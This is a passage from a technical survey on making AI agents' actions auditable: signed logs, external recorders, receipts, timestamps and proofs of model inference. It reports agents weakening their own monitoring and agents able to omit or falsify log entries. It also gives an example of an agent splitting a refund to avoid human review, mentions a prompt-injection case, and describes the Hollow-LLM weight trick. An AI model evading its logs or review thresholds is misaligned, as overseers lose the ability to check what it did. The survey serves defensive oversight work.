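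### Record formats for agents

Several groups have adapted these tools to agents. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording an agent's sessions. A record contains the user's messages, the model's replies, every tool call with its inputs and result, and the model's written reasoning where the provider reveals it. The recorder signs the record when the session ends or at set checkpoints. The format covers eleven kinds of requirement that recur in laws and industry standards on logging, including the EU's AI Act.

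In their IETF slides on *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz and colleagues promised proof that recorded behaviour equals actual behaviour. Their draft, however, acknowledges that a signed record may be false and that nobody can detect changes made before signing. If an operator signs only once, at the end of an eight-hour session, it has up to eight hours to alter the record. The August version of the draft keeps the warning that an agent in control of its own recording can omit or falsify entries.

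A program can check and record an AI agent's tool calls with little delay. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for Aegis, which intercepts each tool call, checks it against a policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. Over 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds to 99 per cent of calls, while a language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis also stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. The team that evaluated Aegis also built it, so an independent test would be useful.

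Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what agents do on their own computers. Zhang's system, PunkGo, keeps this record in a Merkle tree. PunkGo takes 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handles about 400 actions a second. At 10,000 entries, an inclusion proof is 448 bytes and takes about 19 milliseconds to produce, because the software first loads every hash in the tree. This inefficiency made a test with 100,000 entries impractical.

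PunkGo is designed to keep a complete record only of actions that an agent submits, has permission for and has enough resource budget for. In one test, Zhang submitted 20 actions, of which 15 were allowed and 5 were not. As intended, the log contained all 15 allowed actions and none of the other five, though an investigator would probably have been most interested in those five.

The agent also runs commands itself and then reports the result to PunkGo, which checks the report's format but not its truth. A command that the agent doesn't report leaves no entry. PunkGo also doesn't protect against someone with full administrator rights, who could alter the stored entries and rebuild the tree. That may be acceptable for someone who wants protection from an agent on her own laptop, but in the shop's case the payment company is worried about the administrator.

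### Testing a claim to account for every action

*AIVS*, the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (Stone, 2026), is an internet-draft from March 2026 that expired in September. It packs a session's log into one file with a signature, a public key and a short program that checks the log's chain. Stone claims that anyone can use the file to verify that "every action in an agent session is accounted for and unmodified".

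Each row's hash covers seven fields: the row number, the session, the type of action, the tool's name, the cost of the action, the time and the previous hash. It leaves out the action's inputs and outputs. For the refund agent, following the draft's verification steps would give these results:

| What happens to the log | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone changes the tool's name in row 2 and nothing else | Fails, as it should |
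| Someone changes the refund in row 2 from 29 to 290 euros | Passes, because the amount is an input |
| Someone deletes the last row | Passes |
| The agent never logs one of its actions | Passes |
| The agent logs an action that never happened | Passes |

The second and third results are design faults that a revision could correct. Including the inputs and outputs in the hash would protect the amounts. Deleting a row should already make the check fail, because the signature covers a hash of all the row hashes. But the draft's steps only check the rows and the signature on the stored hash, without recomputing that hash from the rows. Signatures are also optional, and without one anybody can edit the log and rebuild the chain. The file also contains its own public key and checking program, so a careful recipient would get both from somewhere else.

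Stone acknowledges the last result, that an agent could fabricate actions and still produce a valid chain. Unlogged actions are a more basic problem, as with the missing 61st request in TrustTrack's log. That log could be identical to the log of an agent that made only 60 requests, so any check that uses only the log must give the same result for both agents. Better hashing cannot change this. Stone lists completeness among the things AIVS proves, but completeness there means only that nobody has inserted or deleted rows. This is a much weaker property than accounting for every action, and the claim to do the latter is wrong.

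Dembowski makes a similar mistake. Under that protocol, the software checks each action against a policy and writes a signed receipt if it refuses one. Dembowski takes a missing refusal receipt as proof that nobody consulted the policy, but the policy may have allowed the action, or someone may have removed the receipt. Sergeev and Ikher (2026) are more careful. In *WEXP Core*, a draft on witnessed records of execution, they treat whether coverage is complete and whether something didn't happen as separate questions that their format doesn't settle.

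The same problem arises if someone cuts the log short before publication. Suppose the shop publishes its root at midnight, and at 23.50 the agent sends card details to an unlisted host. The shop can delete the last ten minutes of entries and publish the root of the shorter log. No outsider has a root that covers the deleted entries, so every proof still verifies. If the shop published every minute, it could still delete up to a minute of entries.

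Missing details can matter as much as missing entries. Nian and colleagues point out that checking a rule against a record can have three results: kept, broken or undecidable. If the shop's log has no field for human approval, nobody can tell from it whether a person reviewed the refunds of 30 euros or more, even if it contains millions of entries. Nian and colleagues leave open how to distinguish an event that didn't happen from one that nobody recorded, but suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase of the agent's work.

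The same team tried to identify which agent wrote which passage after the logs had gone. Its method hides faint statistical patterns in each agent's choice of words, which an auditor can later detect. With four to six agents, it attributed 82 to 87 per cent of tokens correctly. When all agent identifiers were removed, attribution at the level of whole agents fell to 21 to 24 per cent, compared with at most about 4 per cent for other methods. The method could help to assign blame for a leaked report, but it can't show whether the agent followed a rule.

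### Taking the log out of the agent's hands

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring they were under. The obvious response is a recorder that the agent can't reach, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes a design based on one. The user, the agent and each service produce their own records, and a separate auditing service signs and stores them. Services record each request as it arrives, without relying on the agent's account of it. The design also allows an agent to keep its own store, but this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

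Independence from the agent isn't enough for the payment company, which also needs independence from the shop. The shop could use an outside logging firm or a gateway in a TEE. Either could record everything that crosses one boundary but, like cMCP's gateway, would miss traffic that went another way or came from a second agent. (Monitoring a program's calls to the operating system can reveal some of these detours.)

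In Dembowski's protocol, the software prepares a receipt before an allowed action but signs and stores it only afterwards. If the machine crashes or someone switches it off after a refund goes out but before the receipt is stored, the log has no record of the refund. Storing a signed "pending" entry before the action would be safer, because an investigator could then check any pending entry that has no result.

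An outside logger has to handle a lot of private material. Prompts can contain passwords and business secrets, and an agent's reasoning can include guesses about a customer's health. AIVS blanks out any input whose name contains certain words, including "password", "token" and "key". This would hide an input named "keyword" in a product search, but not a field called "bank account" or bank details in the text of an email.

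A better approach is for the shop to keep the entries and give the logger only their hashes. If the shop hashes each entry together with a different random string, as in a commitment, it can reveal individual entries during a dispute. But the logger can no longer check that entries make sense when it logs them, and the shop may later claim to have lost the originals.

### Numbered actions and shared receipts

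Tax offices require businesses to number their invoices in sequence, which makes a missing one easy to spot. The shop's gateway could number the agent's actions in the same way. If the payment company receives requests 41, 42 and 45, it can ask about 43 and 44, and the shop has to produce them. Numbering also makes it possible to detect that someone has cut the log short. If the payment company holds request 812 and the published log ends at 790, entries are missing.

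However, an agent that acts without taking a number leaves no gap, and a second copy of the agent could have its own counter. The numbers help only if recipients refuse unnumbered requests and one trusted counter issues them all. Each recipient can also infer from the numbers how busy the agent is elsewhere. The payment company could use the gap between the numbers on two requests to estimate how much business the shop gives its competitor. A separate counter for each recipient would hide this, but then the payment company couldn't detect an action that involved someone else.

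Receipts with two signatures give each side a copy that the other can't withdraw. The IETF's *XAIP Receipts* (2026), an internet-draft, describes a format in which both the agent and the tool it calls can sign a record of the call. If the shop drops a refund from its log, the payment company still has a receipt with the agent's signature. The tool's signature can also help to check what an agent claims to have done. The two signatures don't establish that the record is correct or that the parties didn't collude, and the draft's July version still lets the agent sign alone. The payment company should probably reject receipts that only the agent has signed, since it would be relying only on the shop's account.

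One party also has to sign first. If the payment company pays before asking for the agent's signature, the agent can keep the money and refuse to sign, much as Alice could refuse to open her box after losing the coin toss. The company can avoid this by demanding a signed request before it pays, but the agent then has to trust the company to return a signed answer.

Receipts weaken privacy because they let anyone who steals the payment company's files prove to others that the entries are genuine. Birkholz and colleagues add that two recipients of the same signed record can match it by its signature and so link what they know about the agent's activities.

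### Pooling what servers know

Each server has a reliable record of the requests it received, and several servers can combine their records to check rules that none could check alone. If the shop's agent sends 40 requests in a minute to one payment company and 35 to another, each company finds it within the limit of 60, but their combined records show 75. In Australia, a warning from the Institute of Health and Welfare about the OpenAI agent's failed attempts might also have helped the Medicare portal.

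Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest that servers could match their records using a shared identifier that accompanies a task from the user's request through every agent and service that works on it. Each participant would include the identifier in its records. This should help parties that cooperate. But the agent in the Medicare case had no login, so the two agencies would have had to recognise it from its network address or the style of its requests.

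The pool would reveal a lot about the shop, including its suppliers, customers and busiest hours. A shared identifier also lets services easily follow one person's agent from site to site. To check the request limit, the two payment companies could exchange only the number of requests in each minute. Checking a rule about where customer data goes would require much more detail. Nian and colleagues list joint audits as an unsolved problem, because each party has only part of the evidence and nobody should have to hand everything to one auditor.

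Standardisation of such audits is at an early stage. Kühlewind (2026) requested an IETF session on the subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July. The architecture that Kühlewind and Birkholz updated in September is still an individual draft.

Numbers, receipts and pooled records all depend on the other party's cooperation. They are useful for the refund agent's dealings with the payment company, but they would not have helped with the message from Maria's agent to the thief, who has no reason to check a number, return a receipt or join a pool. Only a recorder on the agent's side of the connection could have caught that message, and only if it covered every channel the agent could use to send messages.

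### Evidence that has to last

Audit records often have to last for months or years. Birkholz and colleagues list minimum periods of six months under the EU's AI Act, 12 months under the payment card industry's rules and 30 months for US federal cloud services. A court case can take longer. During that time, someone may break the signature algorithm. Genuine signatures would still pass the check, but so would backdated forgeries, and a judge couldn't tell them apart.

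AIVS, Aegis, Dembowski's protocol and XAIP all use the Ed25519 signature scheme, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could break. Replacements exist, but they can fail too. HAWK, a candidate US standard for signatures that quantum computers can't forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, reduces an attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage.

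HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no audit records lost their value. If the shop had been signing its logs with HAWK, every record without other protection would have immediately become doubtful.

Re-timestamping can keep old signatures useful. Suppose the shop signs a record with Ed25519 in 2026. In 2029, it sends a hash of the record and its signature to an independent timestamping service, which adds the date and signs the result with a newer algorithm. If someone learns to forge Ed25519 signatures in 2034, the timestamp still proves that the shop's signature existed in 2029, when nobody could have forged it. Before the newer algorithm becomes weak, the shop gets another timestamp that covers the record, the signature and the first timestamp.

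One timestamp on a Merkle root covers every entry in the log, so renewing the timestamp takes very little work as long as the hash function is sound. If the hash function starts to weaken, someone has to rehash all the original entries with a new one. The shop can't do that for entries it has deleted to protect its customers' privacy.

The shop has to renew its timestamps before the break, and HAWK's case suggests that there may be no warning. It should therefore renew on a fixed schedule and use two timestamps based on different kinds of mathematics, so that one discovery is unlikely to defeat both. A root printed in a newspaper is another good safeguard, because its date doesn't depend on a signature.

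Encryption can also weaken over time, and a timestamp can't fix that. Zhang suggests encrypting each person's entries with a separate key and destroying the key when that person's data must be deleted, though PunkGo doesn't do this yet. If the payment company has kept a copy of the encrypted log, it could still read those entries once someone breaks the cipher, even though the key is gone. The shop would do better to give the company only hashes made with random strings, because nobody can recover a whole conversation from a 32-byte hash, even if the hash algorithm is broken.

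## Proving which model produced an output

Even a complete log of the refund agent's work wouldn't show which model made its decisions. The shop pays an outside provider to use a large model. The provider could save money by switching to a smaller model or by quantizing the large one, which means rounding its weights to fewer digits, and the log would still contain the advertised model's name.

Providers also make honest mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that tool calls from some companies serving the open model Kimi K2 were only 61 to 72 per cent similar to those of a reference version. A bug in Anthropic's service blocked the most likely tokens for weeks before anyone noticed, and some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

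A TEE could measure the weights as they load. This is much faster than the purely mathematical methods, but the payment company would have to trust the chip maker. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model) relies on cryptographic assumptions instead. The provider attaches a proof to its answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights.

### Turning a model into arithmetic

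To run a language model, a computer turns the prompt into numbers and passes them through dozens of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by large grids of weights, called matrices, and applies a few nonlinear functions to the results. A proof of inference has to cover all of these operations.

The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, and it can reuse that commitment for every later answer. The provider must be able to open the commitment in parts, which rules out a plain hash because opening one means revealing the whole file. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a Merkle root over the weights, and each part of the proof has to show that its weights belong to that root.

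Next, the provider translates the model's arithmetic into a finite field, a number system that wraps round at a prime as a clock does at 12. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 50 is 9. Fractions must first become whole numbers, so a weight of 0.37 might become 37. This loses a little accuracy, but every computer then gets exactly the same result, which isn't true of ordinary computer arithmetic. The field's numbers are about 256 bits long in some systems and 31 to 64 bits in recent ones, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026).

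The provider then runs the model in this arithmetic and records every intermediate value. It commits to these values too, and proves that each one follows from the values before it. In Wang's design, every layer gets its own proof, so several machines can prove different layers at the same time. The proof for layer 5 contains a commitment to the layer's input, which must match the output commitment in the proof for layer 4. This requirement stops the provider from combining layers from different runs.

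### A sumcheck by hand

Most of the computation in running a model is matrix multiplication, and each number in the result is a sum of products. A method called sumcheck lets a verifier check a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, without adding up the terms.

Four terms are enough to show how it works. Suppose the weights are 1, 2, 2 and 4, the inputs are 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the provider claims that

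1×1 + 2×4 + 2×2 + 4×5 = 33

The field wraps round at 1,009, but the numbers here are too small for that to matter.

In round one, the provider splits each list in half and draws a straight line from each number in the first half to its counterpart in the second. The line from weight 1 to weight 2 is 1 + x, and the line from weight 2 to weight 4 is 2 + 2x. The inputs give 1 + x and 4 + x. Setting x to 0 gives the first half of each list, and setting it to 1 gives the second half. The provider multiplies the matching lines, adds the results and sends the verifier the polynomial

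p(x) = (1 + x)(1 + x) + (2 + 2x)(4 + x) = 9 + 12x + 3x²

The verifier checks that p(0) + p(1) = 9 + 24 = 33. It then picks a random number, say 3, and calculates that p(3) = 72. Setting x to 3 reduces the weights to 4 and 8 and the inputs to 4 and 7. The provider now has to prove a smaller claim, that 4×4 + 8×7 = 72.

Round two repeats this with the shorter lists:

q(y) = (4 + 4y)(4 + 3y) = 16 + 28y + 12y²

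The verifier checks that q(0) + q(1) = 16 + 56 = 72, picks another random number, say 2, and gets q(2) = 120. Only one weight, 12, and one input, 10, are left. The provider opens its commitments to prove these two values, and the verifier checks that 12 × 10 = 120.

The final weight, 12, combines all four original weights in proportions that depend on the verifier's random choices. If the provider had used a different value for any of them, the result would almost certainly have been different.

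Suppose the provider had claimed 34 instead. It would have needed a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 34, such as 9 + 13x + 3x². At x = 3 this gives 75, while the true value is 72, so the provider would have another false claim to defend. In round two it could send 16 + 31y + 12y², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 75, but which gives 126 at y = 2. The opened values still multiply to 120, not 126, so the verifier rejects the proof.

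Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. The provider therefore escapes detection only if the verifier picks one of those points. The probability of this is at most 2 in 1,009 per round, and about 0.4 per cent over the two rounds. In a field with 256-bit numbers, it is negligible.

A recording of this exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, because the provider and the verifier could have agreed on the random numbers beforehand. The usual fix is to derive each random number from a hash of the messages so far, so that a single proof convinces everybody. Zero-knowledge versions also mask the polynomials, which would otherwise leak information about the weights.

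### Looking up the curved functions

The exponentials in softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and GELU, a nonlinear function used inside each layer, are hard to express as sums and products. So the provider and the verifier agree on a table of valid input and output pairs, and the provider proves that every pair it used is in the table.

Wang's tables each have 65,536 entries, for inputs from −8 to 8 spaced about 0.0002 apart. The tables changed the models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, by less than 0.0001.

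Tables grow quickly with precision, and one for 32-bit inputs would need more than four billion entries. To avoid this, *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes splitting each input into pieces of, for example, 5 to 12 bits and using a small table for each piece. Splitting suits the exponential because, for example, e^3.27 = e^3 × e^0.27, so one table can cover the whole numbers and another the fractions.

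### What the proofs cost

The best-known system for large models is zkLLM, from 2024. DeepProve and zkAgent, both from 2026, prove a whole generated text at once. The company Attestable announced much higher speeds in 2026. Xia and colleagues collected their reported costs:

| System | Model | Reported cost | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for one pass over 2,048 tokens | One A100 GPU |
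| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million | 174 tokens a minute | Server without a GPU |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3, 270 million | 86 tokens a minute | Server without a GPU |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.30 seconds per generated token | Server without a GPU |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | One H100 GPU |

The hardware, models and conditions differ, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable measured its rate on a single sequence of 16,000 tokens and labels the result alpha. As of 12 August 2026, Attestable hadn't declared which proof system it uses, so outsiders couldn't check its soundness.

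Suppose Elena's refund request takes the agent 50 calls to a 13-billion-weight model, with up to 2,048 tokens in each. Each call takes 803 seconds to prove, so proving all 50 takes about 11 hours on one graphics processor. At Attestable's rate, the same number of tokens would take about 32 minutes, which is still too slow for a customer waiting in a chat window.

The 11-hour figure also depends on proving long answers efficiently. A model writes one token at a time, and each token needs another pass through the model. Karvonen and colleagues repeat an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take 18 days, plus 23 days for commitments. The 23 days are a mistake, or at least avoidable, because the provider can commit to the weights once and reuse the commitment. The 18 days are also avoidable, because once the answer exists, a single pass over the prompt and answer gives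 the model's prediction at every position, and the prover can compare each one with the token that follows. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) likewise certifies the finished text instead of every step of writing it. Its proofs take 1 to 3.7 seconds to check, and spreading the proving over several machines raised its speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

Published times can be hard to reproduce. When Xia and colleagues ran zkLLM on a 7-billion-weight model, one layer took 47.8 seconds. At that rate, all 32 layers would take about 25.5 minutes, nearly twice the published time for the 13-billion-weight model. They used a slower type of card and a reworked version of the public code, so this isn't a strict comparison.

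More seriously, the reworked code also didn't tie the values of the weights to the claim, so a proof still passed after someone had changed only the weights. In the sumcheck above, this would be like accepting the provider's word that the final weight was 12. The payment company would need somebody to audit the code as well as the mathematics.

Proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built to multiply 8-bit and 16-bit numbers, and a single multiplication in a 256-bit field requires many of these smaller ones. The prover also has to process every intermediate value. DeepProve needed up to 260 gigabytes of memory to prove 1,024 tokens from a model with only 270 million weights. Xia and colleagues found that proving one layer with zkLLM took 249 to 341 times as long as running it. They then made four changes to the code that should have sped up proving, but some slowed it down, and the total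 time only fell from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. A more promising idea is to run the model in whole numbers, so that its ordinary operation produces the values the proof needs.

For now, *VET Your Agent* (2025) recommends such proofs for an agent's local tools and smaller models, but not for its main language model. The shop could therefore prove that a small classifier approved each message, and use a check that takes less computation for the large model.

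### Running the model again

The simplest of the less compute-intensive checks is to give the same prompt to a trusted copy of the model and compare the answers. But identical models can give different answers, because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It works out (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 disappears in the rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in an order that depends on the chip and on how many other requests they are handling. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model, given the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off, produced 80 different answers.

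DiFR, their replay check, tolerates this noise. Models usually choose each token partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on a seed, a number from which both can generate the same random noise. Each possible token i then gets a score

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's own rating of the token, gᵢ is the noise and T is the temperature, a setting for how much the noise counts. The token with the highest score wins.

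Suppose the agent's next word is either "approve" or "refuse". On the verifier's machine, "approve" scores 2.40 and "refuse" scores 2.37, but the provider's answer contains "refuse". The gap is only 0.03, which rounding could easily explain. A gap of 3 would point to a different model or a different setting. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold it set beforehand using runs it knew were honest.

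In the team's tests, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. DiFR could tell a model with 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes were harder to detect when the provider and the verifier used different chips. For one of the two main models, the verifier had difficulty detecting that the provider had raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

The provider does no extra work, and the verifier can often check an answer three to five times as fast as generating it, because it can process all the tokens at once. But the verifier needs a copy of the weights, which is easy to get for open models. The provider of a closed model would have to let an auditor run the checks.

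Because DiFR gives a statistical guarantee, it is much better at catching a provider that quantizes every answer than one that changes a single word. In the example above, a dishonest provider could have chosen "refuse" on purpose, and the verifier would have attributed it to rounding. Such close calls are rare and usually have only two or three plausible alternatives, but a single word can determine a refund decision.

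If the shop may choose the seed freely, it can also cheat by trying one seed after another until the model gives the answer it wants. If the model approves a bad claim one time in 20, the shop would need about 20 tries on average. The payment company could prevent this by supplying a random number and requiring the shop to derive the seed from that number and the customer's request.

Some methods compare the model's internal values instead of its words. A second version of DiFR does this and can detect 4-bit weights from two tokens. However, these values show only that the model processed the text, not that it generated it, because a provider could write any text, run the genuine model over it and submit the resulting values.

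Raw scores from two different models differ far more than raw scores from two runs of the same model. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) measured this on three-token strings in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*. Rounding noise put two runs of the same model at most 10.9 apart. Quantizing the weights to 8 bits moved the scores at least 3,499 from the original model's, and a single step of further training moved them at least 471.

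They use this gap in a scheme for encrypted prompts. The user hides three test tokens at random places in the prompt and compares the model's scores for them with a published list. The provider can't see which tokens are tests, so it has to run the right model on nearly everything. The scheme requires running the model on encrypted text, which is already slow, but one variant was still about 15 times as fast as the best zero-knowledge method on a single pass of a 7-billion-weight model.

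### Models that rarely repeat themselves

A replay check that compares only the finished texts works well for some models and badly for others. Zhou, whose certificates lapse when an agent's tools change, proposes such a check for the model behind the agent. To see how well it would work, Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models from seven providers at temperature zero and measured how closely the answers matched character by character.

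Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987, where 1 is a perfect match, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 0.823, GPT-4.1 at 0.617, DeepSeek V3 at 0.225 and Kimi K2.5 at 0.169. Two answers from the same model scored 0.538 on average, compared with 0.114 for answers from different models.

These figures look much worse than DiFR's 98 per cent because the two methods compare different things. In DiFR, the verifier reads the provider's text and predicts each next token from it, so one mismatch doesn't affect later predictions. In Zhou's test, the model writes the whole answer again, and once one word differs, everything after it can differ too. Even if each token had a 98 per cent chance of matching, the chance of 300 matches in a row would be about 0.2 per cent.

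Some of the variation may come from the hosts rather than the models. Zhou accessed all nine models through OpenRouter, a service that can send requests for an open model to different hosting companies, each with its own hardware and settings. This could have lowered the scores of DeepSeek and Kimi in particular. Differences between hosts would also be a problem in practice, since an agent's operator may well use such a service.

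An honest replay of Kimi K2.5 looks only slightly more like the original than another model's answer does. At Zhou's best threshold for the character match, 0.146, the share of genuine pairs that fail and the share of mismatched pairs that pass add up to about 43 per cent. Cutting off an agent after one failed replay would punish many honest operators.

Zhou concludes that models with repeatable output belong in the middle of a chain of agents. If the shop's agent passes its work to a second agent that nobody can replay, nobody can trace the result back to the customer's request, even if a third agent processes it faithfully. This seems right, but operators choose models mainly for their ability and price. They could also get more repeatable answers from the same model by fixing the hardware and using software that always adds numbers in the same order, and a check like DiFR's would tolerate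 the differences that remain.

Zhou also offers a proof that two texts match closely enough, without revealing either. It takes 174 milliseconds for 1,024 characters, compared with about two minutes for a rival system that proves the model's whole computation. It is faster because it covers only the comparison of the texts, so it doesn't show that the reference copy of the model was run honestly.

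### Opening a few random paths

The provider can also commit to its whole computation and let the verifier inspect a few random parts. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, published such a method in March. The provider puts all the model's intermediate values into a Merkle tree and sends the root. The verifier picks one of the output values at random and asks the provider to open it, along with the values that feed into it. It then checks that

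aⱼ = φ(Σ wᵢⱼ aᵢ)

Here aⱼ is the chosen value, the aᵢ are the values that feed into it, the wᵢⱼ are the weights between them, and φ is the layer's nonlinear function. The verifier then picks one of the aᵢ at random, checks it the same way, and continues back layer by layer to the prompt.

The team first considered the simpler option of checking isolated values. But when two models differ, the inconsistencies tend to show up in the late layers, so a check in an early layer would often miss them. A complete path always ends at the prompt, which the provider can't fake because the verifier already has it.

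This cuts the provider's proving time from minutes to milliseconds, although the proofs are somewhat larger. The guarantee is weaker than a full proof's because the formal argument covers only a provider that uses a model with substantially different behaviour, so a lightly altered copy might pass. The guarantee also relies on experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B. The team tried several ways of forging the intermediate values, including swapping output scores, and none escaped detection, but someone may yet find a better forgery.

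The method isn't zero-knowledge, because every check reveals some of the model's internal values. It would suit an auditor who queries the same provider repeatedly, since each additional query raises the overall chance of catching a provider that keeps cheating. It is less suitable for deciding whether to release one large payment.

### Two servers and a referee

If the shop hires two companies to run the same model, a referee can settle any disagreement between them with very little computing. Suppose the model has 32 layers, and both companies have committed to their values after each one. The referee first compares the commitments after layer 16. If they match, the companies diverged later, so the referee compares the commitments after layer 24, and so on. Five comparisons are enough to find a layer where the companies started with the same values and ended with different ones. The referee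 can repeat the search inside that layer until a single operation is left, then run that operation to see who was wrong.

This is called refereed delegation. Xia and colleagues cite Verde, a 2025 system that applies it to machine-learning programs. Anchuri and colleagues describe a version for two servers, in which the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. Both companies have to use arithmetic that gives identical results on their machines, or two honest companies could disagree because of rounding.

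The referee can identify the correct answer as long as at least one of the companies is honest. *VET Your Agent* points out that a committee which re-runs the work and votes needs an honest majority. Other schemes accept the first answer unless somebody objects. This avoids most of the repeated work, but it adds dispute procedures and depends on people having enough money at stake to object.

The payment company would also have to make sure that the two companies don't collude. If they return the same false answer, there is no disagreement for the referee to settle. And if the shop uses a closed model, the provider may be the only company with the weights, leaving no second company to hire.

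### What a valid proof establishes

A valid proof of inference establishes only that the model with this commitment produced this output from this input, though the payment company may infer more from it.

The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that they are any good. Xia and colleagues cite an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which a provider keeps a large model's structure and number of weights but chooses weights that reduce the computation to that of a much smaller model. The proof still passes because the provider did run the weights it committed to. An audit that ties a test score to the same commitment, like the one Schnabl and colleagues built with TEEs, would help.

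The input may be false. The shop could tell the model that Elena's boots arrived with a broken sole, and the provider could then prove that the model approved her refund on that basis. Zhou proposes having the sender of each message sign a hash of it, so that the agent can't alter the message afterwards. That would stop the shop from altering a customer's email, but the customer's story could still be false.

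An output with a valid proof of which model produced it may still be false. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) objects to using such proofs in personal agents because a model can correctly compute a confident falsehood. The output may also be harmful or break a rule. If the model decides to pay Elena 29 euros four times to avoid the review at 30 euros, the proof will confirm that the model made that decision. The proof also covers only the model's output, so the software around the model could still send a different amount.

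## Proving that an action followed a rule

The payment company needs to know only whether the refund follows the agreed rule, not how a model with billions of weights reached its decision about Elena's boots. Checking the rule usually takes a few comparisons. A proof that covers only those comparisons can take milliseconds, whereas a proof of the model's whole computation takes minutes. The shorter proof also works whichever model the shop uses.

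### Programs that come with a proof

The idea is older than language models. Operating systems let applications supply small programs called packet filters, which run inside the kernel, the core of the system, and pick out the network traffic the application wants. A malicious filter could read memory it shouldn't have access to. One popular defence was to run filters through an interpreter that checked their memory use, but this was slow.

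Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, had the filter's author attach a proof that the filter was safe. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter without further checks. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, reports that these filters ran ten times as fast as interpreted ones. The method has four steps:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy, such as a list of the memory a program may read.
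2. A simple procedure goes through the program's instructions and produces a logical statement. If the statement is provable, the program obeys the policy. For a filter that reads the 40th byte of a packet, the statement would include the condition that the packet has at least 40 bytes.
3. The author finds a proof of the statement and sends it with the program.
4. The recipient works out the statement again from the program it received, and checks the proof against it.

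The recipient doesn't have to trust the author, and the method uses no cryptography. If someone changes the program in transit, the proof will normally fail, but if it still passes, the changed program is safe too. The author has to find the proof, which can be hard, especially for programs with loops.

Nobody can prove that a large language model will always follow a rule, but each of an agent's actions is much simpler. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a sealed environment called the Airlock, where an agent must attach a proof to every tool call showing that the call follows its contract. The proofs are written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In the paper's example, a travel agency's agent arranges a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros, including fees. If the agent has already committed 1,800 euros and wants a room for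 190 with a fee of up to 15, the total could reach 2,005 euros, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock won't make the booking. The contract also allows the agent to send the family's passport only to the consulate, so the Airlock can stop it from sending the passport to an address in a malicious email without having to recognise the email as an attack.

With ContrAgent, whoever writes the rules has to work out in advance which calls to allow. Under a proof-carrying contract, the parties write down what must stay true, and the agent has to find a proof that each step keeps it true. The proof has to cover every result the tool might return and everything the agent can't see. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds whatever the agent does, as long as the Airlock works and the tools behave as described. They haven't yet tested how often agents can find the proofs in time to do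 useful work.

The Airlock also has to read the facts each proof relies on. If the shop wants to keep some of those facts secret from whoever checks the proof, it needs cryptography.

### Turning a rule into a polynomial

Suppose the shop has insurance against refund fraud. The insurer wants evidence that a human approved every refund, but the shop doesn't want to reveal how much it pays out. Gabbay's certificates of validity are designed for this kind of problem. They start by translating the rule into a polynomial that is zero when the rule holds and positive when it doesn't:

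| Rule | Polynomial |
|---|---|
| x equals y | (x − y)² |
| A and B | A + B |
| A or B | A × B |

Squares are never negative, so a sum of squares is zero only if each square is zero. A product is zero if either factor is zero.

Let a be the refund in euros, and let p be 1 if a human approved it and 0 if not. The rule "the refund is zero or approval is one" becomes

a² × (p − 1)²

For an approved refund of 150 euros, the expression equals 150² × 0² = 0. Without approval, it equals 150² × (−1)² = 22,500, so the refund breaks the rule.

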